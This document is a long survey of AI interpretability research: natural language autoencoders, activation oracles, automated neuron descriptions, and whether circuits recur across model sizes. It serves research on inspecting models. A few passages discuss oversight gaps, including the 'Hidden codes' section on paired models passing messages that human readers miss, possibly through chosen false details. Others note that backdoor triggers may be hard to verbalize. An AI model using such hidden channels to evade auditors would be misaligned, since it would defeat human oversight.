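An English explanation of an activation can be much smaller than the activation. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, each activation has 5,376 numbers, which take about 86,000 bits at 16 bits each. The model's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 18 bits and a 500-token explanation carries at most 9,000 bits, about a tenth of the activation's size. Independent researchers have capped explanations from open models at 150 tokens, which makes the reduction about 32-fold.

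Much of this reduction comes from accepting errors. Gemma's autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, and by the standard rate-distortion formula an ideal code could do that with less than one bit per number, or at most about 4,800 bits per activation. The advantage of English as a code for activations is that people can read it, not that it is especially compact.

An explanation can also raise its reconstruction score by including information that anyone with the transcript already has. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of an explanation. It explained 64% of the variance in Qwen3-8B's activations. Their autoencoder that read activations from 12 consecutive tokens reached about 80%, and its explanations typically repeated about 11 tokens of the text in a row.

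### Gains during training

Reconstruction scores alone can't show whether explanations are informative, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five evaluations in which they knew what the activation should contain. In one, a grader answered classification questions about a text using only the explanation. In another, about 30 multiple-choice questions each had a mark beside one option, either always the correct one or always a wrong one, and the grader had to work out which.

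Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder's classification score rose from 83% to 86%. This autoencoder explained the least variance of the three but had the best results on four of the five evaluations. That is mildly encouraging for larger models, because a worse reconstruction came with more useful text. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose each model's training budget and settings for convenience, and they caution that the three runs are separate demonstrations, not a controlled comparison of sizes. They also expect that a language model reading the original text would do well on all five evaluations.

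Bazzani and Mossing looked for cases where the explanation would help more than the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language and the period when a book was written. With almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from explanations of its own activations than from the text, which suggests that the activations held information the model couldn't report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so finding such hidden knowledge in a stronger model would require harder questions.

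They also found that more training didn't always improve the explanations. All their evaluations improved during the first 100 steps, but by step 500 the explanations had become worse at revealing a text's historical period and the method behind an answer to a maths problem, even though reconstruction was still improving. This is probably because a detail can matter to an auditor but contribute little to the shape of the activation.

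### False claims

Explanations often contain confabulations, which are plausible but false statements. To measure them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split the Opus 4.6 explanations into claims and check each against the text. According to the results cited by Zhang and Turner, 64% of claims about themes matched the text, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. The false claims are usually still about the right subject. For example, one explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a specific source that the text didn't mention.

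When the researchers ran the autoencoder on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this pattern was too noisy to check individual claims. In practice, Anthropic reads the explanations for themes and looks for independent confirmation. All these tests concern claims about the text. Nobody can check claims about what the model was thinking in the same way, though auditors usually want those most.

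Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though true claims help reconstruction more. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained the method on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. They also tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models by having a separate language model read only the explanation and pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

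| Target model | Claims the text did not support | True continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 98% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% | 99% |

An explanation can evidently be very informative even when the text doesn't support most of its claims. In one example, the source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation conveys that the passage reveals someone's real name, but gives three wrong names, including "Tracy Ellzell". The share of unsupported claims is lower for the larger models, but the models come from different families, and the share does not fall between 27 and 70 billion parameters. Unsupported claims include those the text leaves open as well as false ones.

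Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reward, which gives no credit to some informative explanations. Suppose an activation points north, south, east or west with equal probability. An explanation that narrows this to "east or west" is informative, but the average of those two directions is zero, the same as the average of all four. The explanation therefore doesn't improve the reconstructor's best single guess, and it gets no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards explanations that help remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either east or north, "east or west" helps by ruling out north. On Gemma-3-12B, this lowered the share of unsupported claims from 78% to 61%, while the explanations stayed about as useful.

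Bazzani and Mossing tried a more direct remedy, using a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. The explanations became vague when this was done throughout training. Doing it only for the last 50 steps made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. The explanations were little worse in other respects, except that they became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the activations.

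### Hidden codes

Because the two models train together, they could develop conventions that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. These changes should have destroyed any message hidden in the exact wording, but they lowered the variance explained only slightly, and the gap didn't grow during training. Condensing an explanation to two or three sentences lowered the variance explained more, but that also removes real content.

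These tests can detect a code that depends on exact wording or order, but not one that depends on the choice of false details, because a careful paraphrase preserves those. Zhang and Turner suggest that the autoencoder trained on falsehoods may work partly this way, producing particular kinds of false details for particular kinds of text. A reader would then take the details literally, while the reconstructor would use them to infer the kind of text.

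### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the method conflates identifying an activation with explaining it. They imagine an explanation that ties an activation to apologetic vocabulary, such as "sorry", and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The vocabulary alone may be enough to identify the activation. If so, replacing the claim about bad news with a false account of the activation's purpose would barely change the reconstruction score. Reconstruction can show that a text identifies an activation, but establishing what the activation does requires changing it and observing the effect on the model.

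In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the explanations of its activations so that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded", ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random vector. In another experiment, they made a similar edit to a rhyme that the model was planning.

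Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the state to the choice, but say the state could equally be a representation of the instructions rather than a belief about rewards. The experiment is also fragile, since the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and didn't reproduce on Anthropic's public service. Still, the edits tested a prediction about behaviour, which reconstruction alone never does. But researchers need such a test for each important claim, which makes explanations in English somewhat less convenient.

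Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to measure the gap between identifying an activation and explaining it. The test used a released autoencoder, with its own reconstructor as judge. In all 320 comparisons, an explanation matched its activation better than explanations from other conversations did. But it matched better than a copy of itself with one claim changed in only 60% of 35 comparisons, which could be due to chance, since guessing would give 50%. The test also assumed that the original explanation was true. Many claims in these explanations are unsupported, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would push the result towards 50%.

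### Details that the text misses

A score of 0.7 on varied text mostly reflects success at telling very different passages apart. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) tested the released autoencoders on maths problems, whose activations are more alike. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average activation over all the problems was closer to the individual activations than the autoencoder's reconstructions were, so the fraction of variance explained was below 0. On versions of a single problem that differed only in the price of a can of soup, the average was also closer than the reconstructions for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, though Gemma's explanations captured some of the differences.

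Hu and Greenblatt then looked for signs of the model's reasoning just before it answered. On the 123 easiest problems, Gemma was right 45 times. The verbalizer's explanations pointed clearly to the right answer in 42% of those cases, and 16% contained anything like a chain of reasoning. For the 78 wrong answers, the explanations never singled out the answer Gemma gave, and only one contained a chain of reasoning. Even the successes are doubtful, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented explanations after seeing only the problem, and the best of ten reconstructed the activation as well as the real one did. The verbalizer may therefore be recovering the problem from the activation and working out a plausible solution itself. The models may also do little hidden reasoning on these problems, and Hu and Greenblatt want to see the same test on frontier models.

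Verbalizers clearly omit some information that the activations contain. Chalnev (2026) independently developed much the same method in *Cycle-consistent activation oracles* and tested it on Qwen3-8B. After prompts such as "4 * 7 =", the descriptions mostly mentioned numbers like 5, 10 and 12, whatever the answer was. A simple classifier trained on the same activations identified the answer's first digit every time on problems of medium difficulty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the more serious possibility that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor. An explanation that mentions no problem is therefore only weak evidence that there is none.

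### Cost

For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 processors and raised the variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. Outsiders can afford runs of this size. The model page *Qwen3.6 27B NLA RL* describes a run on six newer B200 processors that took about 440 seconds per step, so 500 steps would take two and a half days. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that training could be prohibitively expensive for the largest models, because it involves two more models nearly as large as the target.

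Using the finished autoencoder is the bigger obstacle. Its verbalizer is as large as the target model and writes about 500 tokens per activation, so explaining every token takes very roughly 500 times as much computing as the target used on the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Although each explanation is smaller than its activation, the explanations of a single layer at that length come to five million tokens, which would take a person about 250 hours to read. An auditor therefore has to choose which tokens to examine and can miss something brief.

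This ratio doesn't rise with model size if the explanations stay the same length. That is an advantage over sparse autoencoders, which need larger dictionaries to stay as accurate on larger models, though a sparse autoencoder still takes far less compute to run on each token. Larger models also have longer activation vectors, so an explanation of the same length would have to summarise more.

Two findings could reduce the compute needed to explain a model's activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained for one model still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss in the variance explained, so developers could avoid training a new one for every version. Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over up to 256 tokens, so one explanation covered a whole stretch of text. Explanations of wider windows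 were better at revealing that Qwen3-8B had made up a fact, until the window became longer than the invented passage, but worse at recovering a secret word that showed up mainly at the start of the model's turn.

### Models that answer questions about activations

An activation oracle, a related tool, is a language model trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them, such as whether the text is in French or whether the model suspects it is being tested. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reports that these models work far outside their training examples and improve with larger and more varied training sets. In one test, an oracle uncovered a secret word from a model trained to hint at the word without stating it.

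Asking the oracle a question makes its answer shorter and more relevant, but the oracle can also guess the answer from the question's wording. If a researcher asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle may say yes because the question suggests it. A verbalizer that mentions Russian unprompted provides better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned the Opus 4.6 verbalizer into an oracle with extra training, and rewording the question changed its scores by up to ten percentage points. A simpler method, which first trains the model to recover the preceding text from an activation, often did as well with less computing.

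*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles gave answers too vague to prove wrong, and confidently made things up when the researchers pressed for detail. Many apparent successes came from what the paper calls text inversion, where the oracle recovers the words near the activation and reasons from those. A fair test therefore compares the oracle with an ordinary language model that reads the same words. The forum post *Current activation oracles are hard to use* made this comparison on a question about why a model had changed course in the middle of its reasoning, with four reasons to choose from. The oracle was right 66% of the time and the text-only model 47%, so the oracle does seem to get some information from the activation beyond the nearby words, on a task close to its training. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reduced invention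 and vagueness by training on text that the target model had written and on questions that text inversion can't answer, but the gains were modest.

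## How many neurons can be explained, from GPT-2 to trillion-parameter models

A natural language autoencoder describes a whole activation at once, and a sparse autoencoder first has to learn a dictionary of features. Another approach describes each of a network's existing neurons. Because a model has a fixed number of neurons, researchers can count how many they have explained and compare models. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI could explain fewer than 2% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. In 2026, one of the same researchers put the figure at about 70% for GPT-2 XL and about 90% for a much larger model. These figures measure different things, so much of the increase may not be progress.

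### Explaining, simulating and scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the explanation of neurons. They gave GPT-4 some texts on which a neuron was very active and had it write a short description of what the neuron responds to. In a step called simulation, a model then used only that description to predict the neuron's activity on each token of a text. They scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activity, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

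Suppose a neuron responds strongly to "Titanic" and weakly to "ship". The table compares two descriptions of it on a five-token text.

| Token | Real activity | Predicted from "the Titanic" | Predicted from "general words for ships" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Titanic | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| was | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ship | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Score | | 0.97 | 0 |

The better description omits the neuron's response to "ship", which lowers its score by only 0.03. The score depends mostly on the neuron's strongest activity, so a description can score well without covering any of the neuron's weaker activity.

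GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of them, about 0.3%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and found most of these neurons uninteresting. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses a lower threshold and reports that short descriptions captured more than half of the variance in activity for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Half of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71, since the share of variance is the square of the correlation.

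The method did worse on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. More capable models wrote better descriptions, though even GPT-4 did worse than people. Scores also rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its description. They rose again when the researchers trained the model being explained with a different activation function, the rule that converts a neuron's input into its output.

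GPT-4 was far more capable than the model it was explaining. This advantage disappears at the frontier because the strongest model has no stronger model to explain it. Later studies have kept some of the advantage because they examine open models, which are usually some months behind the best commercial ones. OpenAI also suggested that some neurons may represent concepts that people have no words for, which seems more likely in a model that outperforms human experts.

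### Cheaper descriptions and agents that test them

OpenAI's procedure took a lot of computing, but the research lab Transluce later cut the cost to about $0.046 a neuron, or about $14,000 for a model the size of GPT-2 XL. Transluce automatically described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On a sample that people had also described, the automated descriptions scored slightly better than the human ones, averaging 0.61 against 0.55. At the same price per neuron, describing the roughly 1.3 million neurons in Gemma-3-27B would cost about $61,000, so cost is no longer a serious obstacle to describing every neuron in a model of that size.

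A single short description can fit a neuron poorly if the neuron responds to several things. In *NeuronScope* (2026), one AI agent describes a neuron and another splits the description into separate conditions that each activate it. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) also covers methods for attention heads. One method starts from a neuron that predicts a particular token, finds prompts that strongly activate it, and identifies and describes the heads responsible for that activation.

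Other systems propose an explanation and then try to refute it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that does this for sparse autoencoder features. It writes texts that should activate the feature, texts that shouldn't, borderline cases, and adversarial cases meant to expose a wrong hypothesis. It can also generate rival hypotheses and rank them on seven measures. By default, the agent writes 24 test texts and aims for 80% accuracy, which means getting at least 20 right. With so few texts, a description that gets 20 right could have a true accuracy from about 64% to 93%.

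*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) applies the same idea to the parts of a circuit. The agent must propose what a part computes, which tokens it works on, and what it contributes to later parts. If a test refutes a hypothesis, the agent must address why the hypothesis failed before proposing another.

Asking what a part contributes addresses a limitation of the 2023 method, which described only when a neuron is active. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that responds to full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. The same description would fit in either case and get the same score.

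### The case that neurons are already clean

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. He presents the essay's conclusions as a working hypothesis. Cammarata started the 2023 project at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup.

Cammarata's essay begins with a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014. The neuron responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers had long treated it as a standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that combines unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that the two have in common. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The description "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect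 a response to pool tables, so the new description does more than summarize the old examples. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

Many researchers had explained such neurons by superposition, in which unrelated concepts share neurons because they rarely occur together. Cammarata blames most of the confusion on poor tools, flawed network designs and a pattern called recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

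If a network packs concepts together arbitrarily, a neuron's second meaning could be almost anything. If neurons branch out, the second meaning should be close to the first, and researchers should be able to watch it develop during training. Cammarata reports finding this pattern wherever they looked. In one frontier language model, a neuron responded to "pr", to some web addresses in an encoded format and to some Bengali text. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and the Bengali had a similar link.

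Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with modern design improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the improved one. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly interpretable. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large one had neurons for many kinds of car. If language models behave the same way, neurons should become easier to describe as models grow, although there will be more of them.

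Cammarata used modern AI tools to study a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The essay reports similar findings for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and says a companion paper will give details. A companion paper published in November studied a 35-billion-parameter model, so the claim about trillion-parameter models still depended mainly on the essay's brief report.

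### What changed between 1.7% and 90%

The blog thezvi, which collected reactions to the essay, pointed out that the apparent jump in interpretability from 1.7% to 90% was not a like-for-like comparison. The table shows what each main figure measures.

| Model | Year | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | Neurons whose description scored at least 0.8 | 0.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | Neurons whose description captured over half of the variance | 1.7% |
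| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | Neurons in a sample of 500 with one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |

The 2023 figures measure how well a short text predicts a neuron's activity from token to token. The 2026 figures are based on judgements of whether the things that activate a neuron belong together. A neuron can meet the second standard but not the first. For example, "text about the Titanic" may fit every passage that activates a neuron without predicting which words in the passage activate it.

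GPT-2 XL itself didn't change, so the increase must come from better tools or from the change of standard. Chance in the choice of 500 neurons would move the 70% by only about four points either way. To separate the effect of the tools from that of the standard, researchers could score the new descriptions of the same 500 neurons by the 2023 method.

GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B are harder to compare, because they differ in design and training as well as size, and because Cammarata counted whole neurons in GPT-2 XL but poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron) in Qwen3-32B. A neuron that responds positively to legal language and negatively to recipes would count as two clean poles, but as one neuron with two meanings. The rise from 70% to 90% is therefore weak evidence that larger models are easier to explain, although it runs against OpenAI's 2023 finding that they are harder.

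Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on the layer, on what counts as one thing, and on how weak an activation the auditor considers. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people close to him. Cammarata thinks counting weak activations usually adds related things to a neuron's meaning without making it arbitrary.

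Errors can also make a neuron look worse than it is. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the earlier text. Cammarata looked more closely at a few small samples of strong activations and found that about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata considered dropping the single score, but early readers wanted a rough number.

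According to thezvi, some people at OpenAI compared the essay to the great moments of science, while many interpretability researchers thought it was merely fine. The latter reportedly included Leo Gao, who had worked on the 2023 project. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Nanda thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

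This objection has some force, because an inventive reader can link almost any two things. "Do it yourself" and "iy" are connected only by the neuron's history. Cammarata answers that why things share a neuron matters far more than whether they count as one concept, and that the network groups them because it treats them as similar. The percentages don't test whether the network works this way. The evidence for that comes from watching neurons grow and from descriptions that predict new cases. A label meant to state when a neuron will be active still has to list the offshoots, even if they grew there for a good reason.

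### Testing descriptions on a 35-billion-parameter model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), relies less on judgement. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called the router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts.

They first tested how much the weak activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero on each run. The model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss were 2.0, it would rise by about 0.06, and the model would typically give the right token about 6% less probability. The neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This supports Cammarata's decision to focus on strong activations, but the test kept the real values of the strong activations, so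 it doesn't show how much is lost by replacing them with descriptions.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into distinct functions, or modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, they found a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

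AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of what it does. Using a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison because most of it is on a different subject. If a neuron is active in one passage in a hundred, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron is active, only about 16% of the passages the judge picks out would activate the neuron.

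A harder test uses the simulation step from 2023 inside the model. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then substituted the activity that a model had predicted from the neuron's description. When the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. More than a quarter of the neuron's effect is therefore missing from its description, even in the range where descriptions work best. Replacing every neuron with its predicted activity could do much more damage if the errors add up from layer to layer.

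They also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something the neurons respond to in general, because a description that only summarised the examples an agent had already found would be unlikely to lead to such texts.

Checks of this kind matter because a network's parts can be described even when the network has learned nothing. Sparse autoencoders trained on language models with random weights got automated description scores surprisingly close to those for trained models. A high score may therefore partly reflect patterns in the text. Repairing the model's predictions is a stricter test because it depends on how the model uses the neuron's output.

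### Larger models use more neurons on each token

The companion paper's figures on weak activations come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it reports how many neurons must be kept on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The table shows the model families that don't use mixture-of-experts layers.

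| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew faster than the share fell, so the number needed per token rose in every family. The work of explaining a token grows with the model, but more slowly than its parameter count. Gemma's parameters increased 100-fold, while the number of neurons it needed per token increased about 20-fold.

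Gemma-3-27B needs 286,000 neurons for one token. If each neuron's description were ten words long, reading them all would take about 190 hours, so researchers would have to select neurons for a particular question or leave the reading to an AI model. If 3% of those neurons had no explanation, the model would use about 8,600 unexplained neurons on every token.

inneratom-ai also question how far the result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends on its design. The model has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Once it is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together brings the figure down to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed to respond to very few kinds of token largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard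 statistical method gave nearly the same result. inneratom-ai had not run this check on the model from the companion paper, where the router pays much less attention to which token it is handling. They had also announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim directly.

### What a neuron receives and what it adds

A neuron can look polysemantic from the texts that activate it but have a single clear effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, but Transluce's automated description of the neuron doesn't mention John.

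The neuron has this consistency because it always adds the same direction to the residual stream, multiplied by its activity. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. A count based on outputs would therefore make neurons look cleaner than a count based on inputs. However, an output label such as "adds John" doesn't show when the neuron will be active, and a list of the texts that activate it doesn't show why that activity matters.

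Superposition can also occur elsewhere in a model whose neurons each have one meaning. Gemma-3-27B's roughly 1.3 million neurons all write into activations of 5,376 numbers, so the directions they add must overlap. In older networks, neurons may not be the best units to explain. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, a study of the image model AlexNet, compared neurons with principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. The most important components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. Cammarata would probably attribute this to AlexNet's dated design, but the study doesn't test newer networks.

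### Combinations of neurons

Nanda worries more broadly that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with a neuron for socks, could be part of a plan to take over the world. Both labels could be accurate without revealing the plan. Checking every combination is impractical, since 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs.

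Researchers don't have to check every combination of neurons, because they can trace which neurons produce a given behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, and that a circuit of about 100 neurons could control one behaviour. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so knowledge spread over many neurons can still be interpretable. Both studies started from a behaviour the researchers chose, so their results don't help much with finding combinations nobody has thought to look for.

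Cammarata proposes explaining the whole network. Each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, much as filled-in words help with the rest of a crossword, so the work should get easier as more neurons are explained. On this view, understanding everything may be easier than searching for a vague concept such as deception among unexplained neurons. Cammarata calls it highly speculative that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

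Others think researchers are nowhere near this point. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Newsroom America also reports an estimate from Jacob Hilton of ARC that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the strongest models.

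Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because a neuron may have one recognisable function and still be part of a computation that nobody understands. The count also omits attention heads and gives every neuron equal weight, regardless of how much the model depends on it. Hilton's test of understanding is whether someone can estimate a network's loss without running any samples, and even a complete list of neuron labels would not be enough for that.

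## Whether mechanisms found in small models recur in large ones

Researchers work out most mechanisms in small models, where experiments take less compute, and hope the results apply to larger ones. Three things could carry over. A large model might use the same algorithm as a small one. It might also use corresponding parts, such as attention heads at a similar depth, so researchers would know where to look. Or the tool that found the mechanism might work on the large model with a practical amount of compute. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, two models can follow the same steps with different heads, and a tool can run on a large model without producing an accurate explanation.

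### Induction heads and the Pythia models

The best-known mechanism to recur across model sizes is the induction head, an attention head that Anthropic researchers described in 2022. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it attends to the "ley" that followed the first "Durs" and predicts "ley". Models also complete "Aunt Sally", the example in which attribution graphs left out the interesting step, this way.

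In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) report that the 2022 work found induction heads appear after a model has trained on roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens, whatever its size. They saw the same timing in most of the Pythia models, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same data. Induction heads copy repeated text, which is useful almost everywhere and simple enough for a small model to learn, so they are among the mechanisms most likely to recur.

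Tigges and colleagues then compared whole circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using copies saved at many points in training. They chose four simple tasks, including the Mary-and-John task and completing a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For each saved copy, they used an algorithm to search for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

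On the Mary-and-John task, every model from 160 million parameters up used much the same three-stage algorithm as GPT-2 small. The expected heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect at each stage, and for more than 70% at the stage where heads act directly on the answer.

The heads that performed the task changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, while the model went on doing the task. This model also did not use one type of head that the larger ones used to detect repeats. Heads that suppress repeated words hurt performance on the task in GPT-2 small but helped in Pythia. A researcher who knew the algorithm from one model would know what to look for in the next, but would still have to find the heads that carry it out.

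Circuits also tended to have more parts in larger models. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.9 for the task with years and between 0.6 and 0.72 for the others, but the weaker correlations could be due to chance because there were only about half a dozen models. An explanation of the same behaviour may therefore get longer as models grow, even if the algorithm stays the same.

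Tigges and colleagues tested only tasks that small models can do, and they think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, would show different trends. They also left the Pythia models with 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters out of the circuit search because of the computation required. A model can also be too small to be a useful guide. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a 2026 study of five Pythia models, found that the 70-million-parameter model got 30% to 67% of its test cases right, compared with at least 92.9% for the other four, and that several measures of its circuits differed from those of the other four.

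### Different designs and several mechanisms at once

All Pythia models share one design, so they can't show whether a circuit found in one company's model also appears in another's. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared models of about a billion parameters with different designs and found that their circuits differed. If that is also true above 70 billion parameters, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not carry over to Claude or GPT-4, and researchers would have to search each model separately. This is a conjecture, because the models compared were about 70 times smaller. The paper suggests looking for regularities that hold across a class of designs, such as mixture-of-experts models, instead of transferring particular circuits.

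A model can also use several mechanisms for what a researcher treats as one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that averaging over varied prompts can blend these mechanisms into one misleading circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, the paper's method sorted the prompts for one task into groups and found a circuit for each. The circuit for three-operand problems also worked on two-operand problems, but the two-operand circuit worked only on two-operand problems. A search may therefore fail to find a small model's circuit in a larger one because it used the wrong mixture of prompts.

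### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) tested the tools on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. The researchers chose multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D because only the largest of three Chinchilla models could handle the format. The table shows each model's accuracy when scored on the answer's letter and on its text. Guessing gives 25%.

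| Parameters | Right letter | Right text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

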